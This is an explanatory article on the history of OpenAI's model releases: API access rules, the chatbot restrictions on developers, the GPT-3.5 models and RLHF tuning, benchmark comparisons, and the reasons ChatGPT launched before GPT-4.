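# How ChatGPT's consumer interface changed the way OpenAI releases its models

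## How did people reach OpenAI's models before ChatGPT?

ChatGPT is a chat service that runs on large language models, which are AI systems that produce text. OpenAI released it as a free web page on 30 November 2022. OpenAI began in 2015 as a research laboratory, and before ChatGPT it mainly sold access to its language models to software developers, who built them into their own products. One explanation for ChatGPT's success is that much of it came from packaging, meaning everything around the model that shapes its use: the interface, price, sign-up, defaults, name and safeguards. Judging that explanation requires knowing what the public could already do with OpenAI's models before November 2022, and what OpenAI allowed developers to offer.

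### Base models and instruction tuning

A base model is a language model trained only to continue text. Given the first lines of a recipe, it writes the rest. Jason Rohrer, an independent game designer who built a chatbot on OpenAI's models in 2020, explained how this works on the podcast CodeNewbie in 2021. The model has a vocabulary of roughly 50,000 words and calculates how probable each one is as the next word in the text. After a sentence about a hungry person who goes into the kitchen and peels something, "banana" gets a high probability, "orange" a lower one and "tennis shoe" almost none. The software picks a word, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. A setting called temperature controls how varied the text is. At zero, the software always picks the most probable word; at higher settings, it sometimes picks a less likely one.

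During training, the model also predicts the next word of a real document, and the training program compares the prediction with the word that actually follows. The program then adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to make the right word more probable next time. OpenAI trained GPT-3, the 2020 model that Rohrer used, on half a trillion words, according to Jason Fagone's San Francisco Chronicle story *The Jessica Simulation* (2021).

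A base model continues the text it is given, so it may be as likely to follow a question with more questions as with an answer. Developers steered it by putting a few worked examples before the request, which made the output they wanted the most natural continuation.

Holding a conversation with GPT-3 took extra programming. Rohrer found that when GPT-3 received a dialogue, it would often write its own reply and then the human's next line too. His software had to remove the extra text, and it also stopped the bot from repeating its last reply word for word. The model retained nothing between replies, so the software sent the conversation so far with every new message. Once the conversation exceeded the model's input limit, the earliest part was dropped, so the bot might no longer have a name the user had given ten minutes earlier.

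Instruction tuning is further training that makes a model answer requests instead of just continuing the text. One method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The DeepLearning.AI article *Why ChatGPT Acts That Way* explains that human labelers rate a model's responses, and further training moves the model towards what they prefer. Usually, people compare several answers to the same request, and a second model learns to predict their judgements. Training then adjusts the language model so that its answers get higher predicted scores.

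OpenAI called the models it tuned this way InstructGPT. Its *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reported that developers overwhelmingly preferred them to the base GPT-3 models, although OpenAI had made them for long-term safety research, not for sales. The InstructGPT models also needed fewer worked examples in the prompt. ChatGPT's model came from the later GPT-3.5 series.

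### The API and its two gates

OpenAI opened its API, or application programming interface, on 11 June 2020. An API is a connection between programs. A developer's software sends text over the internet to OpenAI's computers, which run the model and send back the resulting text for a fee. The developer never holds a copy of the model. Alongside the API, OpenAI ran the Playground, a web page where developers could type a prompt and read what the model added.

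Selling access was a change for OpenAI, which had published the weights of its previous model, GPT-2, in stages during 2019. OpenAI (2024) later told a US government agency that it started with a small version and released the full model after seeing no significant misuse. Anyone with suitable hardware could then run GPT-2 without OpenAI's involvement.

OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for offering GPT-3 through an API instead of releasing its weights. First, revenue from the API would help pay for research, safety and policy work. Second, the models were so large and expensive to run that releasing the weights would mostly have helped big companies, whereas smaller ones could afford to use the API. Third, OpenAI could cut off customers who misused the API, but it could not recall published weights.

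Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later gave a less flattering reason in Sequoia Capital's *Sam Altman of OpenAI on Building the ‘Core AI Subscription’* (2025), a live interview at an event held by the venture capital firm. He said that OpenAI needed far more money to train GPT-4 and could not work out what product to build, so it offered GPT-3 to others in the hope that somebody else would find one. Altman was speaking five years after the launch, but his account fits the launch post, in which OpenAI asked newcomers to help explore what the technology could do.

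Developers first had to apply for access to OpenAI's API, which began as a private beta. The beta was free for two months, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI to sell its headline-grabbing text generator as an API* (2020). OpenAI (2020) reported tens of thousands of applications when it licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft in September 2020.

The second gate was OpenAI's review of every finished application before it went live. OpenAI asked how risky and how open-ended the application was, who would use it, and how the developer would deal with misuse. Its early review form also had a field for the applicant's LinkedIn profile. OpenAI published guidelines, but Tingiris (2021) warned in the developer handbook *Exploring GPT-3* that developers could not know whether an application would pass until OpenAI had reviewed it.

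On 18 November 2021, OpenAI began letting developers in supported countries sign up and start using its models immediately, a change it credited to better safeguards (OpenAI, 2021). Developers still needed OpenAI's review before launching an application. For a year before ChatGPT, then, an individual in a supported country could open an account and use GPT-3 in the Playground, although the page was meant for developers and was designed for completing text instead of conversation. Because access to a capable model was already fairly wide, wider access is a weak explanation for what happened when ChatGPT launched in November 2022.

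### Customers, copywriting and DALL-E

The API's first users included the search company Algolia, the study site Quizlet, Reddit, and researchers at the Middlebury Institute. By March 2021, more than 300 applications ran on GPT-3, and the API produced an average of 4.5 billion words a day, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑3 powers the next generation of apps* (2021). Viable used the model to summarise customer feedback from surveys and support tickets. Algolia used it to answer questions from a publisher's archive. Fable Studio used it to write lines for Lucy, a character from a virtual-reality story whom people could talk with.

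In the same post, OpenAI reported tens of thousands of developers, many of whom had no background in software engineering. Most were probably experimenting, since there were only 300 applications.

Few of the applications became substantial businesses. In 2025, Altman told Sequoia Capital that the only real ones he could remember were a few companies that sold copywriting, meaning advertisements and other marketing text, because GPT-3 was good enough to pay for there and almost nowhere else. He again named copywriting as the only category in which customers had built a real business in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*, published the same year. Algolia did sell a GPT-3 product, so Altman presumably means companies whose business depended on the model, not established firms that added it to existing products.

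Altman noticed that people also liked to talk to the model in the Playground, even though it was, in his words, "terrible at chat". This second use earned no one much money. Altman told Stratechery that OpenAI had discussed building a chatbot before the API existed but had judged the models too weak.

OpenAI's first product for the general public was DALL-E, which generates images from written descriptions. Altman pointed this out when the Sequoia interviewer called ChatGPT the company's first consumer product. OpenAI opened a beta of the second version, DALL-E 2, on its own web page in July 2022, four months before ChatGPT, and Altman remembers it as doing okay. At that time, OpenAI still left it to its customers to offer its text models to ordinary users.

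### The rules on chatbots

OpenAI limited what those customers could build. From the start, it considered open-ended applications, which let people generate large amounts of text from any prompt, especially easy to misuse. It preferred designs that kept a person in the loop, filtered the output, capped its length or confined it to certain topics.

OpenAI had specific rules for chatbots, some of which can still be found in discussions on its developer forum. In one undated thread, *Safety guidance*, a developer building a general chatbot named Raven listed the subjects that seemed to be off limits: legal, medical and financial advice, romantic or sexual conversation, and mental health, including loneliness. An OpenAI employee replied that open-ended chatbots were then "a disallowed use case".

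The written guidelines, which the thread also quotes, were slightly less strict. OpenAI did not encourage chatbots for social conversation, but it occasionally approved them if they had very strong controls, and it expected the developer to show that the bot could keep strictly to a few named topics. It applied the same standard to bots for general friendship and did not allow flirtatious bots at all. Because of the topic limit, a developer could hardly offer conversation about anything, as ChatGPT later did.

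OpenAI's reasons appear in a second undated thread, *Understanding the Guidelines for Chatbots*, where a reply to a frustrated developer quotes the documentation. A chatbot might:

- give false information in an emergency, for instance to someone asking whether to seek medical care
- persuade people to believe harmful things about a group
- distress a user, or encourage self-harm or gambling
- incite violence
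- cause physical damage, if a developer had connected it to machinery.

OpenAI meant to reduce these risks by, among other things, limiting chatbots to "a clear business or user-value purpose".

The developer who started the thread found the rules arbitrary and said that OpenAI had changed them while an application was halfway through development, so that it was no longer allowed. Another argument in the thread was that a game character can say false or violent things without misleading anyone, yet the topic bans applied to games too. One participant suspected that the ban on romantic replies protected OpenAI's reputation more than it protected users.

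The thread also contains evidence for OpenAI's side. A team had built a general-knowledge chatbot on GPT-3 for its own use, without content filters. The chatbot gave good answers about places to visit in Hawaii. But when the team asked whether using certain racist words was racist, it said no, and it gave the same answer when they rephrased the question.

Some people reached OpenAI's models through AI Dungeon, a text adventure game made by the company Latitude, in which players type any action they like and the model writes what happens next. A WIRED report in the AI Incident Database described the game as relatively unconstrained access to OpenAI's technology, and noted that OpenAI had excused Latitude from the filters it required of most customers. In early 2021 Latitude learned that players were publishing stories depicting the sexual exploitation of children, and OpenAI then prohibited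 such content. According to AI Dungeon's *OpenAI and Filters*, OpenAI let Latitude choose between building its own filters in a very short time and adopting OpenAI's filters, which would also have blocked the fantasy violence common in adventure games.

By March 2022 OpenAI had stopped hundreds of actors who were trying to misuse GPT-3. It had expected political disinformation above all, but the misuse it found included spam for dubious medical products and people role-playing racist fantasies. Open-ended chatbots are well suited to such role-play, so the caution about them has some basis in observed behaviour. That does not settle whether a near-ban was the right response, since OpenAI could also have used filters and monitoring, which it later came to rely on.

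### Project December

The best-known clash over the rules concerned Jason Rohrer's chatbot site, Project December. Rohrer wrote it in the summer of 2020, first on GPT-2 and then on GPT-3, which he accessed with a private beta login from a Twitter follower. Fagone's *The Jessica Simulation* describes how visitors could talk to ready-made characters such as Samantha, a friendly companion, or create their own from a short description and a sample of how the character spoke. Joshua Barbeau, a Canadian freelance writer, entered a few real messages from his fiancée, who had died eight years earlier, and a paragraph describing her, then talked with the simulation for ten hours.

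The site charged for conversation because OpenAI charged Rohrer. As Rohrer told CodeNewbie, OpenAI billed for both input and output text, which made dialogue unusually expensive because the software might send thousands of words of earlier conversation to get two sentences back. A $5 account came with 1,000 credits, and 100 credits bought about 16 replies from GPT-3, so each reply cost roughly three cents. Rohrer ruled out a free version because he knew that AI Dungeon's free demos had run up computing bills of $20,000 a month.

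The Chronicle published Barbeau's story in July 2021, which brought the site far more visitors, and Rohrer asked OpenAI for more capacity. Within days, OpenAI raised concerns that users could train bots to be racist or overtly sexual, according to Futurism's *OpenAI Shuts Down GPT-3 Bot Used To Emulate Dead Fiancée* (2021), and set conditions, including an automated monitoring tool. Rohrer refused. He told CodeNewbie that recording and flagging people's conversations would grossly violate their privacy. OpenAI had given him two examples: a depressed user who asks the bot about suicide and gets encouragement, and a voter who asks it whom to vote for. Rohrer conceded that the first was serious but thought the second was silly. On 1 September 2021 he posted OpenAI's notice on Twitter and called it Samantha's death sentence. Samantha ran for a while on weaker models before Rohrer shut the bot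 down.

Rohrer had never gone through OpenAI's review and had used someone else's login, so OpenAI had grounds to act regardless of its chatbot rules. His case is still good evidence that people already had the idea of a general chatbot, since anyone with $5 could use one built on GPT-3 more than two years before ChatGPT.

Project December is weaker evidence about demand, because few people would have stumbled on it. Rohrer made it as an experiment, with a deliberately cryptic name and an interface that imitated a computer terminal of the early 1980s. The site explained almost nothing about itself and cut conversations off when the credits ran out. Futurism reports that the public paid it little attention before the Chronicle article. These design choices could explain that, so it doesn't necessarily show that a chat interface alone was not enough.

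### October and November 2022

OpenAI stopped requiring prior approval for developers' applications shortly before it launched ChatGPT. According to the change log in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), the company told developers on 25 October 2022 that they no longer had to wait for approval after submitting an application, as long as they complied with its policies. OpenAI's registration form from this period asks for a description of about two sentences and a link to a screen recording of under two minutes. In a forum thread called *New Open AI App Review Process*, one developer described the new arrangement as a sort of self-assessment. On 9 November, OpenAI dropped registration altogether and said that it would look for violations with a mix of automated and manual monitoring.

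OpenAI stopped checking applications in advance, but neither log entry mentions chatbots, so it is unclear whether OpenAI also relaxed its requirements for them. A developer who launched an open-ended chatbot that November may still have risked losing access.

No outside company had built a hugely popular chatbot on GPT-3 by then. For most of the API's life, anyone who wanted to release a general chatbot to the public had to get it past reviewers whose guidelines all but excluded it, so the lack of a popular one is poor evidence that developers had failed to see what a chat page could do. Developers were asking on OpenAI's own forum for permission to build general chatbots, and one team had built one to play with. Packt's *Creating chatbots*, a section of Tingiris's handbook, taught readers how to make them with GPT-3 and called the subject "so much fun".

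Developers faced obstacles besides the rules, and it is impossible to know how an unrestricted chatbot built on GPT-3 would have fared. The base model was poor at dialogue, and developers got instruction-tuned models only partway through the period. An outside company would also have had to pay OpenAI for every reply, so it is hard to imagine anyone but OpenAI offering a free service on ChatGPT's scale. Developers who started work after the notice of 9 November had at most three weeks before OpenAI released its own free chatbot.

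## How new was the model behind ChatGPT?

Developers could already use close relatives of the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI had offered one through its API since at least March 2022, and it added another two days before it launched the chatbot. The more similar ChatGPT's model was to these, the more of the difference in public reaction was due to its packaging.

### The GPT-3.5 models

OpenAI's name for the family is GPT-3.5. These are the members that matter here:

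| Date | Model | Training |
|---|---|---|
| By 15 March 2022 | code-davinci-002 | Base model, trained on text and code |
| By 15 March 2022 | text-davinci-002 | code-davinci-002 plus supervised tuning on good answers |
| 28 November 2022 | text-davinci-003 | Improved text-davinci-002, with RLHF |
| 30 November 2022 | ChatGPT | A GPT-3.5 model plus supervised tuning and RLHF on conversations |
| 1 March 2023 | gpt-3.5-turbo | The chat model that ChatGPT used by then |

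OpenAI called its largest GPT-3 model "Davinci". It had 175 billion parameters, or weights. The March 2022 date comes from a post in which OpenAI introduced text-editing tools and named both 002 models as its latest versions. Analytics India Magazine dates those tools to 15 March.

OpenAI trained the GPT-3.5 series on text and code from before October 2021, according to a description from its website quoted in an answer on Microsoft's support site. The base model, code-davinci-002, was good at completing code, and OpenAI presented it as a version of Codex, its model for programmers.

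OpenAI made text-davinci-002 by supervised tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers. According to *A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2023), people wrote some of these answers, and models generated the others, which human labelers had rated seven out of seven.

For text-davinci-003, OpenAI added RLHF, so the model also learned from comparisons between better and worse answers. The Decoder's *GPT-3.5* shows the difference with a question about which software frameworks suit a web application and what their pros and cons are. Text-davinci-002 named three frameworks and added that each had pros and cons, while text-davinci-003 wrote a numbered list with the strengths and weaknesses of each. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's work on making models do what users want, said that the new model scored higher on human preference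 ratings "without being fundamentally more capable" than the base model. The tuning also needed very little data and computing power compared with the original training.

OpenAI trained ChatGPT in much the same way, but on conversations. According to the launch post (OpenAI, 2022), trainers first wrote dialogues, playing both the user and the assistant, with suggestions from a model. OpenAI converted its InstructGPT examples into dialogues, mixed them with the new ones and tuned the model on the mixture. It then took conversations that trainers had held with the chatbot, picked one of the chatbot's messages at random, generated several alternatives and asked trainers to rank them. OpenAI used the rankings for RLHF and repeated this process several times.

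Developers waited three months for official access to the chat model. OpenAI's announcement of 1 March 2023, *Introducing APIs for GPT‑3.5 Turbo and Whisper*, describes gpt-3.5-turbo as the same model ChatGPT used.

### A name that came late

People who used text-davinci-002 in 2022 did not know that it was no longer GPT-3. OpenAI had announced it as the latest version of GPT-3, and its name differed from its predecessor's by one digit. Some users noticed a change. One replied to OpenAI's forum announcement, *Introducing Insert and Edits Capabilities*, that the new model, unlike text-davinci-001, handled information from after the start of the pandemic well, and asked whether the two were the same size.

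The name GPT-3.5 became public only around ChatGPT's launch, in a model index for researchers on OpenAI's website. The day after the launch, a TechCrunch report, *While anticipation builds for GPT-4, OpenAI quietly releases GPT-3.5*, called it "previously-unannounced". By then text-davinci-002, a GPT-3.5 model, had been in the API for more than eight months.

OpenAI did not say what the newest models in its API were, which could mislead researchers. *Instruction Induction* (May 2022) tested whether models could work out an instruction from a few examples of it. It used the newest API model of each size and assumed that these were the models from OpenAI's published InstructGPT research. The largest reached at least 75% of human performance on 13 of 24 tasks, far ahead of the original GPT-3. If that model was text-davinci-002, some of its lead may have come from the newer base model and not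 from instruction tuning.

The name InstructGPT also caused confusion, because people who said ChatGPT was built like InstructGPT could mean different models. OpenAI's published InstructGPT models were tuned versions of GPT-3, and the main ones were trained with RLHF. OpenAI also used the name for text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-002. Both had only supervised tuning, and text-davinci-002 had a GPT-3.5 base.

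### Altman's ten months

In January 2023, an interviewer asked Sam Altman why ChatGPT had surprised people so much (StrictlyVC, *OpenAI Sam Altman Interview*, 2023). Altman replied that the model had been in OpenAI's API for "10 months or something" before OpenAI made the chatbot, and that he had expected somebody else to build one. He said OpenAI had kept trying to persuade people to build products around dialogue. He did not mention that OpenAI's own rules had all but excluded general chatbots for most of that time.

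The remark is roughly right about the base model and its supervised version, which OpenAI released on 15 March 2022, eight and a half months before it launched ChatGPT on 30 November. The speaker may have rounded up to ten. OpenAI released InstructGPT at the end of January, ten months before the launch, but those models came from GPT-3.

The chat model behind ChatGPT was new to the public. Developers had no official access to a dialogue-tuned model until March 2023, and they first got a GPT-3.5 model trained with RLHF of any kind just two days before ChatGPT appeared. OpenAI had shared earlier versions of the chatbot only with private testers. OpenAI cofounder John Schulman said in *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* (Heaven, 2023, MIT Technology Review) that this testing had lasted a few months.

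Leike was more careful than Altman in the same interview, saying that "the same basic models" had been in the API for almost a year but that OpenAI had made ChatGPT better aligned with what people wanted to do with it. Liam Fedus, a scientist who worked on ChatGPT, said it came from the same language model as InstructGPT, with some conversational data and small changes to the training. OpenAI had not wanted to oversell it as a big advance. Fedus said the conversational data turned out to have a large positive effect.

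### Which version ran first?

It is still uncertain which GPT-3.5 model OpenAI tuned to make the first public ChatGPT. In the launch post, OpenAI mentioned only "a model in the GPT‑3.5 series", which finished training in early 2022. A week after the launch, AIwire (2022) reported that ChatGPT was based on text-davinci-003. Ye and colleagues also trace the later gpt-3.5-turbo to text-davinci-003.

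Labels that outside programmers found point to text-davinci-002 instead. Notes for an unofficial ChatGPT programming library, hosted by the software security company Socket, mention a model labelled text-chat-davinci-002-20221122. If the last eight digits are a date, this version existed on 22 November 2022, six days before OpenAI released text-davinci-003. The notes also mention a version ending in 20230126, which a programmer found in the ChatGPT website's network traffic and then used through the API. The release notes for another library, *github transitive-bullshit/agentic v4.1.0*, state that OpenAI had quietly given this later version to selected partners and that ChatGPT used it "to some extent".

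Such labels are weak evidence. In a later thread on OpenAI's forum, *Is there a documented version of Plus vs API?*, a subscriber reported seeing text-davinci-002 in the web address of chats that used GPT-3.5 Turbo, so OpenAI may have kept an old label when it changed the model. Even if the label was accurate, ChatGPT did not run on text-davinci-002 as developers knew it, because OpenAI had trained ChatGPT with RLHF and text-davinci-002 without it. OpenAI's launch post confirms that the company tuned ChatGPT for dialogue, but which model it started from remains an open question.

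### What tuning did to GPT-3

OpenAI never published a controlled comparison of ChatGPT's model before and after tuning. The closest substitute is its earlier experiment on GPT-3, which *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes in detail.

OpenAI used a screening test to hire about 40 contractors. They wrote example answers for some of about 13,000 training prompts, and the researchers tuned GPT-3 to imitate answers like these. For another 33,000 prompts, the contractors ranked four to nine answers from best to worst, so each ranking gave between six and 36 pairs of answers to learn from.

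The researchers used these pairs to train a reward model, which gives each answer a score, r. For each pair, training reduces the quantity

−log σ(r(preferred answer) − r(other answer)),

where σ is a function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. If both answers have the same score, σ is 0.5 and the loss is about 0.69. If the preferred answer scores three points higher, σ is about 0.95 and the loss falls to about 0.05. The reward model therefore learns to score answers in the order that the labelers chose.

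In the last step, the researchers used these scores to adjust the language model on 31,000 more prompts. A penalty kept it from drifting too far from the supervised version. They also mixed in some of GPT-3's original training data so the model would lose less of what it already did well.

Most of the prompts used to train InstructGPT came from people who had tried earlier versions in the Playground. About 46% were requests to generate text, and 11% were requests for ideas. Chat made up 8.4%, so the InstructGPT models were trained on some conversation before OpenAI built a dialogue dataset.

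Labelers then compared how models answered prompts from customers whose data the researchers had kept out of training. They preferred the answers of a tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion parameters, labelers preferred the tuned model's answers 85% of the time.

GPT-3 did better when its prompt opened with text designed to make it follow instructions. Two of the researchers spent an hour each looking for such text, and the tuned model's win rate fell to 71% against GPT-3 with this kind of prompt. Anyone building a product could have added such text without retraining the model, so a skilled developer could already get part of the benefit of tuning.

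For ChatGPT, the most useful result is that labelers preferred the GPT-3 model tuned with both supervised learning and RLHF to the one tuned with supervised learning alone about 73% of the time. Developers had had a supervised GPT-3.5 model, text-davinci-002, since March 2022, but RLHF versions reached them and the public in the last three days of November. If RLHF helped GPT-3.5 as much as it helped GPT-3, people who tried ChatGPT would usually have preferred its answers to those of text-davinci-002. This is an extrapolation, because the base models differed and OpenAI had also trained text-davinci-002 on top-rated answers from other models.

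The tuned models also made things up less often. In tasks such as summarising, where the answer should contain only information from the prompt, they did so 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

The results of a preference test like this depend on who judges. The labelers had to guess what customers wanted from their prompts, and they agreed with each other only about 73% of the time. But a separate group of labelers, who had produced no training data, preferred the tuned models at about the same rate. The prompts could also have favoured InstructGPT, because customers had written them for it. The researchers repeated the test with prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3, and the results hardly changed.

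The preferred models did worse on some standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French to English. Ouyang and colleagues call this loss an "alignment tax". Mixing in the original training greatly reduced the loss on most of these tests.

### ChatGPT against the API models

Researchers could compare ChatGPT with related models more easily once gpt-3.5-turbo was in the API. *Is ChatGPT a General-Purpose Natural Language Processing Task Solver?* (Qin, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compared ChatGPT with text-davinci-003 on 20 datasets, without giving either model worked examples. The table shows some of the results. For the reasoning tests, it gives each model's better score from two attempts, one with an instruction to think step by step and one without.

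| Test | ChatGPT | text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|
| School maths problems (GSM8K) | 78.9 | 59.5 |
| Positive or negative opinion (SST2) | 93.7 | 88.8 |
| Yes-or-no questions about a text (BoolQ) | 87.3 | 84.7 |
| Reasoning about a dialogue (MuTual) | 76.2 | 75.2 |
| Finding names in a text (CoNLL03) | 53.2 | 53.5 |
| Summaries of conversations (SAMSum) | 31.0 | 32.4 |
| Everyday cause and effect (COPA) | 82.0 | 93.0 |
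| Keeping track of coin flips (Coin Flip) | 65.8 | 97.8 |

ChatGPT was much better at arithmetic but much worse at the Coin Flip test, which requires keeping track of whether a coin is heads up. It led by one point on the only dialogue test. The COPA result is based on only 100 questions, while the Coin Flip test had 500.

ChatGPT also leaned towards answering "yes". In a test of whether one sentence followed from another, it scored higher overall than text-davinci-003 but did worse when the answer was "no". It was right 92.5% of the time when the sentence did follow, against 70.6% for text-davinci-003, and 78.6% of the time when it did not, against 90.8%. Qin and colleagues suggest that the human ratings behind RLHF may have encouraged this tendency.

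Ye and colleagues tested six GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 models on 21 datasets and found that the chat model, gpt-3.5-turbo, performed similarly to text-davinci-003 on most tasks. The chat model did worse at reading comprehension, labelling parts of speech and identifying how people or things in a text are related. Without worked examples, text-davinci-003 scored about 67 and the chat model about 55 on SQuAD 1.1, a reading test that scores answers by how much their wording overlaps with the correct answer. The base model, code-davinci-002, scored about 84, though on a sample of only 100 questions.

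Some of this loss came from how the test is scored. The correct answer is usually a few words, and the chat model tended to reply in full sentences, which often contained the right words but lost points for the extra ones. After both models were shown three worked examples with short answers, the chat model scored about 81. Text-davinci-003 improved almost as much, to about 90, so the chat model's full sentences do not explain the whole gap.

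ChatGPT's summaries had a similar problem. They averaged 37 words, compared with 23 for text-davinci-003's and 20 for the reference summaries. OpenAI had acknowledged in its launch post that ChatGPT was often too wordy, partly because its trainers preferred longer answers that looked more comprehensive. But when Qin and colleagues told ChatGPT to use no more than 25 words, its score fell slightly further.

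None of these comparisons isolates the effect of dialogue tuning. Ye and colleagues suspect that gpt-3.5-turbo was a smaller model than text-davinci-003, which could explain some of the losses. Gpt-3.5-turbo was also not the model released in November 2022. OpenAI had updated ChatGPT several times by March 2023, and Qin and colleagues ran their tests that June.

Later experiments on models with public weights avoid part of this problem, because researchers can test the same model before and after chat tuning. *From Raw Corpora to Domain Benchmarks* (2025) compares six such pairs on specialist knowledge. Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B-v0.3 did worse in every field after tuning, while Llama3.1-8B and Qwen2-1.5B declined less and occasionally improved. How much chat tuning hurts performance evidently depends on the model and on how its developer tunes it, so the results for GPT-3.5 may not hold for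 other models.

In *Exploring ChatGPT's Ability to Rank Content* (2023), human raters put ChatGPT well ahead of text-davinci-003 and gave it more than four points in all six kinds of task. ChatGPT's own ratings showed only a small gap between the two models.

Schulman told Heaven that ChatGPT and the earlier models did not differ substantially on standard benchmarks but that ChatGPT was "more accessible and usable". The test scores mostly fit that description, though arithmetic was the main exception. Ouyang and colleagues had already explained why benchmarks might not measure what users noticed. Public datasets mostly contain tasks that are easy to mark, such as classification and short factual questions. These made up about 18% of customers' API requests, while writing and brainstorming made up about 57%.

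### A model for taking turns

In its launch post, OpenAI compared ChatGPT's and InstructGPT's responses to a request to describe Christopher Columbus's arrival in the US in 2015. InstructGPT wrote that he was very excited to be there. ChatGPT pointed out that Columbus had died in 1506, then described how he might have reacted to the visit. OpenAI picked the example, so it shows what the company was aiming for, not how often ChatGPT responded this way.

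Leike told Heaven that some of the training was specific to conversation. The chatbot was supposed to ask a follow-up question if a request was unclear, make clear that it was an AI system, and refuse requests it should not carry out. A follow-up question is useful on a chat page, where someone can answer it, but a nuisance to a developer whose software is built to receive a one-word label. The training only partly worked, and OpenAI conceded at launch that ChatGPT usually guessed what a user meant by an unclear request instead of asking.

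OpenAI also changed the form of the input. Earlier GPT models received a single block of text, which is why Jason Rohrer had to write software to stop GPT-3 from adding the human's next line. The chat models that OpenAI offered in March 2023 took a series of separate messages, each labeled with its author. OpenAI still recommended gpt-3.5-turbo for many uses other than chat, and early testers had switched from text-davinci-003 with only small changes to their prompts.

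OpenAI made ChatGPT by taking a model it already had and training it to behave in ways that suited a chat page, so "the same model with a new interface" is too simple a description. If a developer had built an identical page for text-davinci-002 in the summer of 2022, it would probably have been a worse chatbot than ChatGPT.

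## Why did OpenAI launch the chat interface before GPT-4?

When OpenAI launched ChatGPT with GPT-3.5 in November 2022, it already had a better model, GPT-4, which had finished training in August. OpenAI had first planned to release GPT-4 and the chat interface together, but it released GPT-4 the following March. OpenAI's leaders have given several different reasons for separating the two releases, some of them years later.

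### A stronger model in testing

GPT-4's completion date comes from OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, which describes the model's risks and safeguards. The company published it in March 2023 as an appendix to the *GPT-4 Technical Report*. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's cofounder and president, and Sam Altman have repeated the date in interviews.

In November 2022, OpenAI had a chatbot it could release, but GPT-4, a better model, still needed work. In August the company had begun recruiting outside experts, eventually more than 50, to look for dangerous behaviour in GPT-4. An early version with few safeguards could help people plan attacks or find websites selling illegal goods. OpenAI trained the model to refuse such requests and built software to detect misuse. The company was still testing the launch version on 10 March 2023.

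OpenAI's staff had been using GPT-4, a better model than GPT-3.5, for months. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* lists scores of 86.4% for GPT-4 and 70.0% for GPT-3.5 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic and professional subjects. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, GPT-4 scored 67.0% and GPT-3.5 scored 48.1%.

### The chatbot OpenAI shelved

OpenAI nearly abandoned the chatbot before launching it. According to the Fortune article *The inside story of ChatGPT* (Kahn, 2023), a team started building it in early 2022 to improve OpenAI's language models. The team wanted to use reinforcement learning, and conversations would supply constant feedback on whether the model had done what the user wanted. But the response from testers was lukewarm. Brockman told Fortune that testers weren't sure what to talk to it about.

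OpenAI then tried to build expert chatbots for particular professions, but it lacked the right data to train them. It went back to the general chatbot almost as a "Hail Mary", and Brockman remembered thinking, "I don't know if this is going to work."

Forbes gave a similar account in February 2023 (quoted in Willison, 2025). It reported that OpenAI shelved the chatbot in the autumn and returned to it in November. By then the specialised versions had failed to catch on inside the company, and tools such as the image generator Stable Diffusion had set off a boom in AI products.

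### Altman's and Brockman's later explanations

Altman gave a fuller account to Stratechery in 2025. He said that OpenAI had planned to build its chatbot on GPT-4, and that many colleagues feared nobody would care about one built on GPT-3.5. He and a few others worried instead that if people who had seen neither GPT-4 nor a good chat interface got both at once, they would feel as though a machine had passed the Turing test. In this test, a machine counts as intelligent if people who converse with it cannot tell it from a human.

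Altman therefore wanted to release the chat interface first, as a research preview. Most of his colleagues disagreed, and he made the decision himself. He still expected to launch GPT-4 in January, so he wanted the chatbot out before the holidays. The preparations were so hasty that his staff nearly launched the product as "Chat with GPT 3.5". Altman rejected that name when he returned from a trip, and settled on "ChatGPT" that day or the next.

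Brockman gave another reason in September 2026, in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*. He had been certain that GPT-4 would change the world, and he wanted the engineers to practice with ChatGPT so that OpenAI would have "battle-tested" infrastructure for serving a language model before GPT-4 arrived. He said he had not expected ChatGPT to take off until it had the better model.

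Press reports from early 2023 also give competition as a reason for the launch. Willison's *How ChatGPT Kicked Off an A.I. Arms Race* summarises a New York Times story of the same title, which reported that OpenAI released ChatGPT mainly to avoid being upstaged by other companies. The Forbes account similarly links the change of plan to the boom around Stable Diffusion. Neither Altman nor Brockman mentioned rivals when they explained the launch to Stratechery.

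OpenAI was also raising money at the time, and in January 2023 Microsoft announced a new investment of as much as $10 billion. There is no direct evidence that the fundraising influenced the decision to launch. Kahn notes that a cynic might connect the two, but OpenAI said the timing was a coincidence. Most of the staff also expected the product to flop, so launching it would have been an odd way to impress investors.

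The accounts agree that OpenAI decided late and that few people inside the company thought much of the chatbot. They seem to conflict on what OpenAI had planned in the autumn. Altman remembers a plan for a GPT-4 chatbot, while Fortune and Forbes describe a general chatbot set aside in favour of expert ones. Both could be right if OpenAI shelved only the GPT-3.5 version, but that is a guess.

In 2023 Brockman described the launch as a gamble on a product that testers had not taken to, but in 2026 he emphasised its role as a rehearsal for GPT-4. The earlier account is closer to the events and less flattering, which counts in its favour. But in January 2023 OpenAI had not yet released GPT-4 and had a commercial reason to say little about how the chatbot fitted into its plans for the new model. Altman also gave his explanation after ChatGPT had succeeded, when it was easy to remember a hurried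 decision as a careful one.

People inside OpenAI may well have supported the launch for different reasons. Fear of rivals explains the hurry better than the other reasons do. OpenAI could have waited if its only concern had been surprising the public, and it could have tested its servers with a smaller, invited group if they had been its only concern.

### Why staff expected so little

Before the launch, OpenAI had to pay its roughly 200 testers to use ChatGPT. Brockman told Stratechery that a close look could find some signs that people wanted the product, but that the overall picture was discouraging. He had told Forbes in 2023, "None of us were that enamored by it."

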